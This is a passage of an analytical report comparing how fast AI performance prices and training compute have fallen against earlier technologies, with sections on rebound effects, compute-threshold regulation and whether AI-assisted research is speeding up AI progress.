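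Sequencing a genome is also a fixed task, while the average fall in AI prices combines many levels of performance, including new ones whose prices have only begun to drop. The price of a single benchmark score is a closer comparison, and its fall already slows in a similar way in Roodman's data. But after two years, that price is still falling much faster than the cost of sequencing did after 2012.

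## What the cases share and where they differ

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the long-run cost of any earlier technology covered so far. How much faster depends heavily on the years and prices chosen. The difference almost disappears when AI is compared with DNA sequencing during the two years when sequencing costs fell fastest.

### Epoch AI's ranking

In September 2026, Roodman and Bye compared AI's 13-fold yearly fall in price with the price declines of four other technologies. They found that AI is getting cheaper 4 times faster than DNA sequencing, 6 times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973.

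Figures such as "18 times faster" appear to be ratios of continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly factors. They can't be ratios of the yearly factors themselves, because dividing AI's factor of 13 by 18 gives less than 1, which would mean battery prices were rising. The natural logarithm of 13 is 2.56, and an eighteenth of that is 0.142, which corresponds to a 1.15-fold fall each year, or about 110-fold over the 33 years from 1991 to 2024. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast ...* (2026) gives the fall in Epoch AI's battery data as about 100-fold. The same check works for computing, where a sixth of AI's rate over 61 years gives a 200-billion-fold fall, and TechSpot reports "hundreds of billions".

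In plainer terms, batteries took 18 years to fall in price as far as AI does in one.

| Technology | AI's lead | Fall in one year | The same in percent | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 13-fold | 92% | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 1.9-fold | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 | 1.5-fold | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 1.15-fold | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity | 54 | 1.05-fold | 5% | 15 years |

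The trends in AI and computing overlap because AI runs on computer chips, so the fall in its price includes the effect of better chips. If chips account for a 1.5-fold fall each year, models and competition account for the remaining 8.7-fold.

### Short records and best years

Epoch AI's detailed price data for AI begin in 2023, and Roodman and Bye use coarser evidence to extend the trend back to November 2021. The other series cover decades, so their averages combine periods of fast and slow decline. Suppose AI prices fell 13-fold a year for five years and then stopped falling. The average decline over the full 21 years would be 1.8-fold a year, about the same as for DNA sequencing.

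Comparing AI with the best years of the other technologies removes some of this advantage.

| Technology and period | Fall per year | AI's lead in these years | AI's lead in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing, October 2007–October 2009 | 10-fold | 1.1 | 4 |
| DNA sequencing, October 2007–January 2012 | 5-fold | 1.6 | 4 |
| Computing, 1985–1995 | 2.1-fold | 3.5 | 6 |
| Battery packs for stationary storage, 2025 | 1.8-fold | 4.3 | 18 |

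The battery figure is the weakest of these because it covers one year of oversupply and the price rose 23 percent the next year. Epoch AI's electricity series has no published yearly figures to compare.

The price of AI at a given score also falls fastest just after that score is first reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly, the price falls about 350-fold over those two years, compared with 100-fold for sequencing in its best two years. AI's continuous rate of decline is then about 1.3 times that of sequencing.

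A technology's age is a poor guide to when it will improve fastest, so AI's youth is a weak reason to discount its speed, as people sometimes do. Solar power did improve fastest early on. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. The price fell about 10 percent a year after 1980, which implies about 17 percent a year before then. But the price of computing fell faster in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1950s, and sequencing costs fell most sharply six years into the published series.

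### The cheapest model and the average price

For each score, Epoch AI uses the price of the cheapest model that reaches it, while the battery and sequencing figures are averages. The AI figure still describes a real option, because a programmer can switch to the cheapest adequate model more easily than a buyer in 2024 could get the best battery price in the world.

The market-wide studies of AI prices allow a more like-for-like comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that AI prices fell 3.4-fold a year, which is 1.9 times as fast as DNA sequencing, rather than 4 times, and 2.9 times as fast as computing, rather than 6 times. The headline version of Zhu's index fell 2.1-fold a year, only 1.1 times as fast as sequencing, 1.7 times as fast as computing and 5.1 times as fast as batteries. Zhu also applied the method that statistical agencies use for software, which tracks the price of the same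 product from month to month, and found that AI prices fell only about 10 percent a year, more slowly than batteries. This method badly understates progress because it misses nearly everything that new models bring, much as the old price indexes missed the change from candles to electric bulbs.

The measured fall in cost also depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues cite results by Erol's team in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's cost figures for FrontierMath barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

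AI's first place in the ranking is fairly secure for a buyer who always chooses the cheapest adequate model. For the average buyer, AI's lead is much smaller. Its pace is one to two times that of DNA sequencing and two to three times that of computing.

### What studies of many technologies found

Four or five comparisons are too few to show what is normal. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by "hindcasting", which meant fitting each formula to the data before a certain year, forecasting the later costs and measuring the error.

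Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, but the generalised Moore's law, which ties cost to time, was almost as accurate. The two laws predicted nearly the same costs because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* later confirmed that Wright's law does only slightly better, and that when one law is far off, the other is usually wrong in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula that combined both laws because it forecast very badly, although it fitted past data well.

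Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to make the forecasts. They also found that computers and other information technologies improve exponentially, like the other technologies, but faster.

#### How much the rates differ

Farmer and Lafond estimated yearly rates for 66 technologies. Costs fell 57 percent a year for DNA sequencing, 44 percent for hard disks, 39 percent for transistors, 10 percent for solar panels and 2 percent for American milk. The cost of nuclear electricity rose. Benson and Magee estimated rates for 28 broader fields of technology, which *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists. Researchers have used patent data to explain some of the differences.

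Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of the 66 technologies, including petrol, cane sugar and nuclear power, and left these out of their forecasting tests. Their results therefore show how reliable a trend is once a technology is known to be improving, but someone judging a young technology can't be sure that it is.

#### Why some designs improve slowly

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), by McNerney and colleagues, offers one explanation for the different rates. In their model, a technology consists of components that affect one another. An engineer who changes one component must also change the ones that depend on it, and keeps the new versions only if their combined cost is lower. On average,

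cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(d·γ))

where d is the number of components that must change together and γ is the difficulty of improving a single one. If γ is 1 and each component can change alone, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. If three components must change together it takes 8 times as many, and with ten it takes 1,024 times as many.

By this reasoning, AI should improve quickly where developers can change one thing at a time. They can often swap in better training text, store parameters in fewer bits or install faster software without redesigning the network. The network's own parts seem more interdependent, since Gundlach's team found that the gains from several transformer components overlapped heavily. The speed of improvement also depends on how long each attempt takes. A NanoGPT speedrun takes minutes, while the faults in a new Cornish engine often appeared only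 after long use. However, the model behind this reasoning was not built for neural networks, and nobody has measured d for one.

### How far ahead a trend can forecast

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and K is the typical size of the shocks. A shock is permanent in this model. After a bad year, the forecast starts from the new, higher price and does not assume that the price will return to its old trend line. If K is known, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is

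error = K·√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from estimating the trend from only a few years of data. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back.

Tests on 53 technologies supported this pattern for horizons of up to 20 years, although the errors were larger than the simple formula predicts because good years tend to follow good years. Corrected for this, the method gave a central forecast for solar panels in 2026 of about $0.22 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range of roughly $0.04 to $1.20. Chinese panels sold for $0.11 that September and American ones for $0.30. The forecast was consistent with both prices, but its range was very wide.

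#### Applying the method to AI

The main difficulty with AI is estimating K. Doing so from the series itself requires at least four yearly changes, and most price series for a single score are too short. Epoch AI's 2025 data, for example, gives only two changes in the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond: a 75-fold fall in the first year and a roughly 4-fold fall in the next nine months.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, so their data on other technologies can give a rough estimate of K for AI. A straight line fitted to the data gives a K of 2.0 at AI's rate of improvement, and a curve gives 1.0. Both are long extrapolations, because AI's continuous rate is three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the dataset. The table uses the lower value and treats the 13-fold trend as five yearly changes.

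| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 percent range | Price of a task that costs $100 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold fall | 1.5- to 110-fold | $0.90 to $66 |
| 2 | 170-fold fall | 6- to 4,500-fold | $0.02 to $16 |
| 3 | 2,200-fold fall | 30- to 160,000-fold | under $0.01 to $3.30 |

A two-year forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. With the higher K, the two-year range would run from a nearly fourfold price rise to a 100,000-fold fall. Such a rise is implausible for the cheapest adequate model, because the old model often stays on sale at its old price.

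Even the table's ranges may be too narrow. They leave out the tendency of good years to follow good years, and they apply the average trend to every score, although the cost of reaching older scores is already falling more slowly. In DNA sequencing, a genome in October 2012 cost about 95 times what the trend of 2007 to 2009 would have predicted, a larger miss than the table allows for after three years.

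Even at the low end of the range, the decline is 6-fold in two years, or 2.5-fold a year, which is faster than the long-run average for every other technology in Epoch AI's ranking.

### The cases side by side

The rates in this table measure different things (fuel, light, operations or money), so they are best for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Case | Gain per year | Period | Main causes | Known limit | Interruptions |
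|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, training compute for fixed performance | about 3-fold for typical models | 2012–2025 | transformer, balance of size and data, later training stages | none proved | none clear, but large differences between tasks |
| AI, price of fixed performance | 13-fold for the cheapest model, 2.1- to 3.4-fold across the market | 2021–2026 | better models, competition, cheaper chips | cost of chips and electricity, but the least computation needed is unknown | no market-wide fall from January to July 2026 in Zhu's index |
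| Steam power, work per unit of fuel | 1.02-fold | 1712–2024 | separate condenser, high pressure, turbines | Carnot limit | Cornish gains shrank from about 1846 |
| Lamps, light per watt | 1.04-fold | about 1800–2010 | filament, fluorescent and LED designs | 250 to 370 lumens per watt for good white light | slow progress within each design |
| Computing, cost per calculation | 1.6-fold | 1945–2006 | transistors, then ever smaller ones | Landauer limit, and about 200-fold more energy efficiency for conventional chips | slowdown in 1975–1985, end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s |
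| Classical algorithms, median family | 1.06- to 1.28-fold, depending on problem size | since the 1940s | a few large jumps | proved minimum for some problems | stalls lasting decades |
| Solar panels, cost per watt | 1.11-fold | 1980–2012 | research, larger factories | amount of sunlight, cost of materials | silicon shortage in 2005–2008, price rises in 2026 |
| Lithium batteries, price per kilowatt-hour | 1.15-fold | 1991–2024 | chemistry, larger factories | energy each chemistry can hold, cost of materials | price rises around 1995 and 2008, and in 2022 and 2026 |
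| DNA sequencing, cost per genome | 1.8-fold | 2001–2022 | new kind of machine | cost of chemicals, machines and labour | near-plateau in 2012–2015 |

Nearly every trend stalled or reversed at some point, and most recovered. Nagy and colleagues forecast solar prices just after panel prices had risen. They expected the long-run decline to resume, and it did. The silicon shortage and the sequencing plateau each lasted about three years, almost as long as the period covered by Epoch AI's detailed series for AI prices. The lack of a long stall in that series is therefore weak evidence that AI will avoid one.

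### Which analogies hold for AI

Of the earlier technologies, classical algorithms are the best match for how AI models become more efficient. In both fields, a new method costs almost nothing to copy, progress comes partly in jumps, and some gains grow with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Growth in compute alone would then look like algorithmic progress. Davidson argues that the distortion is small if a company measures progress every few months. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the design's advantage in this example would grow about 4 percent in three months, but more than fivefold over eleven years.

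The analogy fails in one respect, because there is a proven minimum amount of computation for sorting a list but not for answering a science question.

DNA sequencing comes closest to AI in speed of improvement, and it shows that two years of rapid progress can be a poor guide to the next three. But the sharp fall in sequencing costs came mainly from one change of method, which laboratories could make only once, and a single supplier then dominated the market. AI's gains have come from many sources, including data, network design, later training, software and chips, so progress should slow less if any one of them runs out.

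People most often compare this trend to Moore's law. The comparison holds for the spread of capable software to smaller machines, but it works less well as a model of steady progress. Chip designers could use Dennard's rules to predict how a 30 percent shrink would affect speed and power. AI's scaling laws predict the effect of more parameters and data, but AI has no comparable rule for how much the next invention will save.

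Solar panels and batteries are good precedents for the link between a growing market and falling costs, but poor ones for learning by doing, because copying a model takes no manufacturing skill. Material shortages also affect AI less directly. A rise in lithium prices makes every new battery more expensive, while a chip shortage makes computation more expensive but doesn't change how many operations a model needs.

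The main lesson from steam engines and lamps is that a new design can start out no better than the old one. Their pace of improvement has little bearing on AI. Their limits have little bearing either, because no one has found an equivalent of Carnot's formula for the computation a task requires. The closest thing is a model's estimated storage capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes from experiments rather than a law of physics and limits only the recall of facts.

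## What efficiency gains were used for

Efficiency gains save resources unless people use them to do more. With coal and lamps, people often did so much more that total energy use rose. American carmakers used most of their gains to make cars more powerful and heavier, and AI companies have mostly used theirs to build stronger models and serve more customers.

### Jevons on coal

In the 1860s, many people in Britain feared that the country's cheap coal would run out. Others answered that better engines and furnaces would make it last. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that burning coal more efficiently would raise the total amount burned.

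If a blast furnace needs less coal, making iron becomes more profitable and attracts investment in new furnaces. The price of iron falls, demand rises, and the new furnaces can burn more coal than the old ones save. In Scotland, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds while the industry's total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than 30-fold. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the coal savings, because railways and other new uses were also raising demand for iron.

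Efficiency can also make a new use worthwhile. Thomas Savery's steam pump, which came before Newcomen's engine, needed so much coal that hardly anyone ran it, so in total it burned almost none. In 1865 the steam plough could barely compete with horses, and Jevons expected a more efficient engine to make it common.

Jevons made an exception for coal burned at home, about a third of the total. He thought that if households learned to heat their rooms with less coal, most of what they saved would be left for later generations.

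### When total use rises

Rebound is the share of an expected saving that is lost to greater use. With a rebound of 20 percent, people get 80 percent of the expected saving. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total resource use rises, which economists call backfire.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price:

amount used = constant × price^(−ε)

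If lamps become twice as efficient and electricity is the only cost of light, light costs half as much. People then use 2^ε times as much of it, so their electricity use changes by a factor of 2^ε/2.

| Elasticity (ε) | Light used | Electricity used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | 183% |

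When efficiency improves, total electricity use rises if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. A fall in the price of AI likewise raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1. If electricity is only part of the cost, doubling efficiency lowers the price by less than half, so the rebound in use is smaller.

### Demand for light

In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) estimated how this elasticity changed in Britain over three centuries. Their data already show a break around 1900. The fourth column shows how light use per person would have grown if demand had risen in proportion to both income and the fall in price (an elasticity of 1 for each).

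| Period | Fall in price | Growth in income per person | Expected growth in light use | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 32-fold | 1.8-fold | 59-fold | 230-fold |
| 1900–2000 | 100-fold | 5.3-fold | 530-fold | 51-fold |

By one set of estimates, the price elasticity of demand for lighting was about 1.2 until the 1840s and peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s. At the peak, doubling the efficiency of lamps would have raised the energy used for lighting by about 60 percent. The elasticity fell below 1 around 1900 and was about 0.6 in 2000, when doubling efficiency would have cut energy use by about a quarter.

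Gas lighting spread among the middle classes from the 1840s, and kerosene lamps reached poorer households from the 1860s. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that once light was good and cheap enough, people could work, study and meet at night, which made them want much more of it. As these habits became ordinary, further price cuts had less effect on demand.

The estimates for single decades are uncertain. Each is an average over many overlapping 50-year periods, and the researchers left out some income results from the mid-nineteenth century because they were implausibly negative. Responses also differ between buyers. Fouquet and Pearson cite rebound estimates of 5 to 20 percent for household lighting generally, and 50 to 200 percent for poor rural homes in India in the 1990s.

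### Power and weight in American cars

People can also use an efficiency gain to improve the product itself. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, studied nearly all passenger vehicles sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. Fuel economy rose only 15 percent, but it could have risen almost 60 percent if vehicles had kept their 1980 weight and power.

Knittel compared car models to estimate how much fuel economy falls as weight or power rises, then tracked how that trade-off improved each year. For passenger cars, cutting weight by 10 percent raised fuel economy by over 4 percent. Measured in logarithms, about 30 percent of the technical gain went into fuel economy and 70 percent into other qualities. Average horsepower rose 107 percent and weight 26 percent, according to MIT News. Many buyers also switched from cars to light trucks, which include SUVs.

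Fuel prices and regulation probably influenced this choice. The inflation-adjusted price of petrol fell 30 percent between 1980 and 2004, and the government did not tighten the fuel standard for cars after 1990. Technical progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when petrol was expensive and standards were rising.

### Spending and energy use in AI

AI developers have used their gains much as the carmakers did. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year. Since a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year, a fourfold rise in spending buys roughly six times as much computing power. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI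 Chip Users explorer*.

Energy use is also rising. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Even so, AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and all data centres together used 17 percent more.

If energy per task fell tenfold and electricity use rose 1.5-fold, AI data centres did about 15 times as much work. The major model providers reported three times as many active users, so work per user rose about fivefold. This estimate is rough because the same data centres also train models. But users have clearly moved to tasks that need more energy, and the IEA notes that generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Answering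 every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 1 percent of the electricity that data centres use.

The IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. In a later IEA scenario, it reaches roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

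### Lower prices or better abilities

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the combination of cheaper computing and rising total spending "Classic Jevons Paradox". The alternative explanation is that people spend more because AI can do more, and would have done so even if prices had stayed the same.

Revenue offers a rough test of how strongly demand responds to lower prices. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion a year later, a 4.6-fold rise. If lower prices caused all of it, the 3.4-fold yearly fall in price that Zhang and colleagues found across the market implies an elasticity of about 2.2, well above the peak of 1.7 for light. The 13-fold fall for the cheapest adequate model would imply an elasticity of 1.6, but most customers don't switch models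 that quickly.

The first months of 2026 are stronger evidence that better models, rather than lower prices, drove revenue growth. Combined revenue reached $105 billion by August, although Zhu's index shows no fall in the price of a given level of capability from January to July. You and Bye suggest that the new growth came from coding agents, which became useful to many more people around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue had jumped similarly after ChatGPT, from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023. However, Zhu's index misses any savings from models that use fewer tokens, so the cost of completing a task may still have fallen in 2026. Some of the growth may also have come from people discovering what existing models could do.

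Better abilities therefore probably explain more of the recent growth than lower prices do, but the two are hard to separate. A coding agent that cost $10,000 a day would have few customers, so efficiency helps turn an ability into a product. Jevons expected it to do the same for the steam plough. The companies also spend much of their money on research and training to build stronger models.

Demand for light slowed, but demand for AI shows no sign yet of doing the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand grows about 10-fold. While customers are waiting for capacity, an operator who doubles a model's efficiency can sell twice as many tokens, and the data centre uses as much electricity as before.

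### Access and performance

Efficiency also affects who can build a model with a given ability. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect (the same performance for less money) and a performance effect (better performance for the same money). In their example, at first none of a large developer, a smaller company and an individual can afford to train a model with some new ability. The large developer trains one first, then the company, and finally the individual.

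Even as training costs fall, developers with smaller budgets can wait years before they can afford to match a large developer's model. Suppose that model costs $1 billion to train today and training costs fall 4.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware and algorithms together. A company with $10 million could train an equally capable model after about three years, and an individual with $10,000 after nearly eight. By the time the company can do so, a large developer still spending $1 billion could do training that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

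Large developers can extend this lead by raising their budgets and keeping their best methods secret. But others don't always have to train their own model. They can pay to use the leader's model, steal it, or download an open-weight one. Small open-weight models have trailed the frontier by only about 6 to 12 months on several tests, and once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies.

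Dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, should spread in the same order. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest developers addresses the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should use this time to prepare. For example, a leader's stronger model could find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The researchers note that this may not work where attack is much easier than defence, possibly including biotechnology.

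### Laws based on training compute

Several laws require extra scrutiny of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But as methods improve, developers need less compute to train a model of the same ability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models that could be dangerous.

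*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies this range to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a dangerous ability that now takes ten times that much compute.

| Fall in compute per year | Time until the ability falls below the threshold | Threshold needed after two years to cover the same abilities |
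|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This weakens one defence of fixed thresholds, which is that they only have to catch the first model with a new ability, and that model usually comes from a developer with a very large budget.

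Thresholds based on training compute can also miss capability that a model gains during inference. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it if it uses enough computation for each answer. Ord adds that many methods of this kind stop helping after a point, which limits the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold it examined covers training and none creates duties based on inference.

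### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. *Beyond Training* describes a detailed proposal for updating the EU's threshold, but the proposal does not cover inference. Regulators would also have to choose how fast to lower the threshold, and the low and high estimates in the table differ by a factor of 400 after two years. They would miss dangerous models if they lowered it too slowly and burden small developers of harmless models if they lowered it too fast.

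*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

where a and b are weights. The paper calls this approach imperfect. The right weights would probably differ between tasks, and nobody knows when training ends how much inference later users will pay for. A fixed limit on this score would also become outdated as algorithms improve. Ord thinks that adding inference to the threshold would face serious problems, and suggests instead that a second, lower training threshold might help.

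Barnett considers a much stricter system, in which governments ban training above a threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. Training is easier to control than running the finished model, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs and running the model takes only a few. But with continued progress, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and the approach would probably fail if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

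Restricting research could delay this, but Barnett acknowledges that the restrictions would be hard to enforce. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments might hide their own programmes. Fairly few people can currently advance the frontier, which makes a secret programme harder to staff, but AI systems that can do the research would remove that obstacle.

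## Whether AI efficiency will keep improving

AI models have become more efficient because companies have put more and more people and computing power into improving them. If those inputs stopped growing, efficiency would probably still improve, but by less each year. Progress could instead speed up, mainly because AI systems now do part of the research.

### People, experiments and AI systems

Researchers think of ways to improve a model, write code to test them, and need computing power to run the tests. In an Epoch AI article, Denain and Wu write that the final training run is only the last step of a long and expensive search. Before that run, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases.

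Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown roughly 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to figures from earlier work collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). AI systems are a newer source of research labour. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. It sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the overall shares.

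A simple formula for how these inputs combine comes from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

speed of progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI systems, and research compute is the computing power used to run experiments. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46, doubling research compute alone by about 1.37, and doubling both by 2. The exponents are rough assumptions, but the formula captures the main point that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

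### Why steady progress has needed growing inputs

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that research effort has risen steeply in many fields without speeding up progress. For example, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Economists describe this pattern with a growth model, which Tadepalli applies to AI:

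yearly growth of technology = δ × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size could improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires research effort to keep growing.

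In Tadepalli's central estimates, AI efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. If hiring stopped, efficiency would keep rising, but the yearly gain would shrink to about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. This calculation assumes that staff are the only input and that nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

### The case for a slowdown

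Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's total, so their share of it has risen. Epoch AI expects that they could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. A company that started with 10 percent of the world's AI compute and grew sixfold a year, while the total grew 3.3-fold, would hold all of it in less than four years. The total could grow faster, but yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion.

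Slower growth in compute would reduce efficiency gains because companies could run fewer additional experiments and would gain less from methods that save more compute at larger scales. The transformer's measured advantage over the older LSTM design grew 63 percent a year while training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and the same relationship held, that advantage would grow about 15 percent a year.

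Some of the easiest improvements can be made only once, and developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and data. This argument is weaker than the one about compute, because new improvements keep appearing. Few outsiders in 2022 would have predicted the gains from reasoning models.

A slowdown could be hard to notice at first. Epoch AI warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of this progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, future gains would depend heavily on whether developers can keep finding or generating better training data.

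### Why scaling needs repeated efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that progress would become unaffordable without regular efficiency gains. The argument starts from the scaling law for pretraining loss:

L = E + K/C^κ

E is the unavoidable loss, C is compute, and K and κ are constants. With κ at 0.063, the value Lu uses for illustration, cutting the avoidable loss by 10 percent takes about 5.3 times as much compute, and halving it takes about 60,000 times as much.

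Lu treats C as "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would require, whatever shortcuts the developer takes. The energy needed is then

energy = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here combines better chips, less precise arithmetic, designs that use only part of the network, and software that keeps the chips busy. If it doubles b times a year and a developer spends the same physical resources every year, the avoidable loss after t years is this fraction of its starting value:

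(1 + (2^(bt) − 1)/(b·ln 2))^(−κ)

The table works this out for ten years.

| Efficiency doubles | Avoidable loss that remains after ten years |
|---|---|
| never | 86% |
| every two years | 75% |
| every 16 months | 69% |

Even the fastest of these rates removes less than a third of the avoidable loss in a decade. Developers have progressed faster by also raising their budgets, but a budget that grew fourfold a year would be a million times as large after ten years. Lu is therefore right that long-run scaling needs repeated doublings of efficiency, but that does not mean they will happen. Lu compares them with Moore's law, which held for decades partly because chip makers organised their investment around it. The argument also concerns pretraining loss, but the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 became much more capable with almost no change in that loss.

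### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

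Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

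Outsiders cannot check much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and no lasting change in pace. Unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less plausible. Anthropic also redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

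The index tracks how capable the best models are and doesn't measure how much compute a fixed score takes. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, so better methods probably account for most of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

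#### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

Capability grows through both more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and total growth doubles while the contribution of compute stays the same, methods have to contribute three times as much as before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

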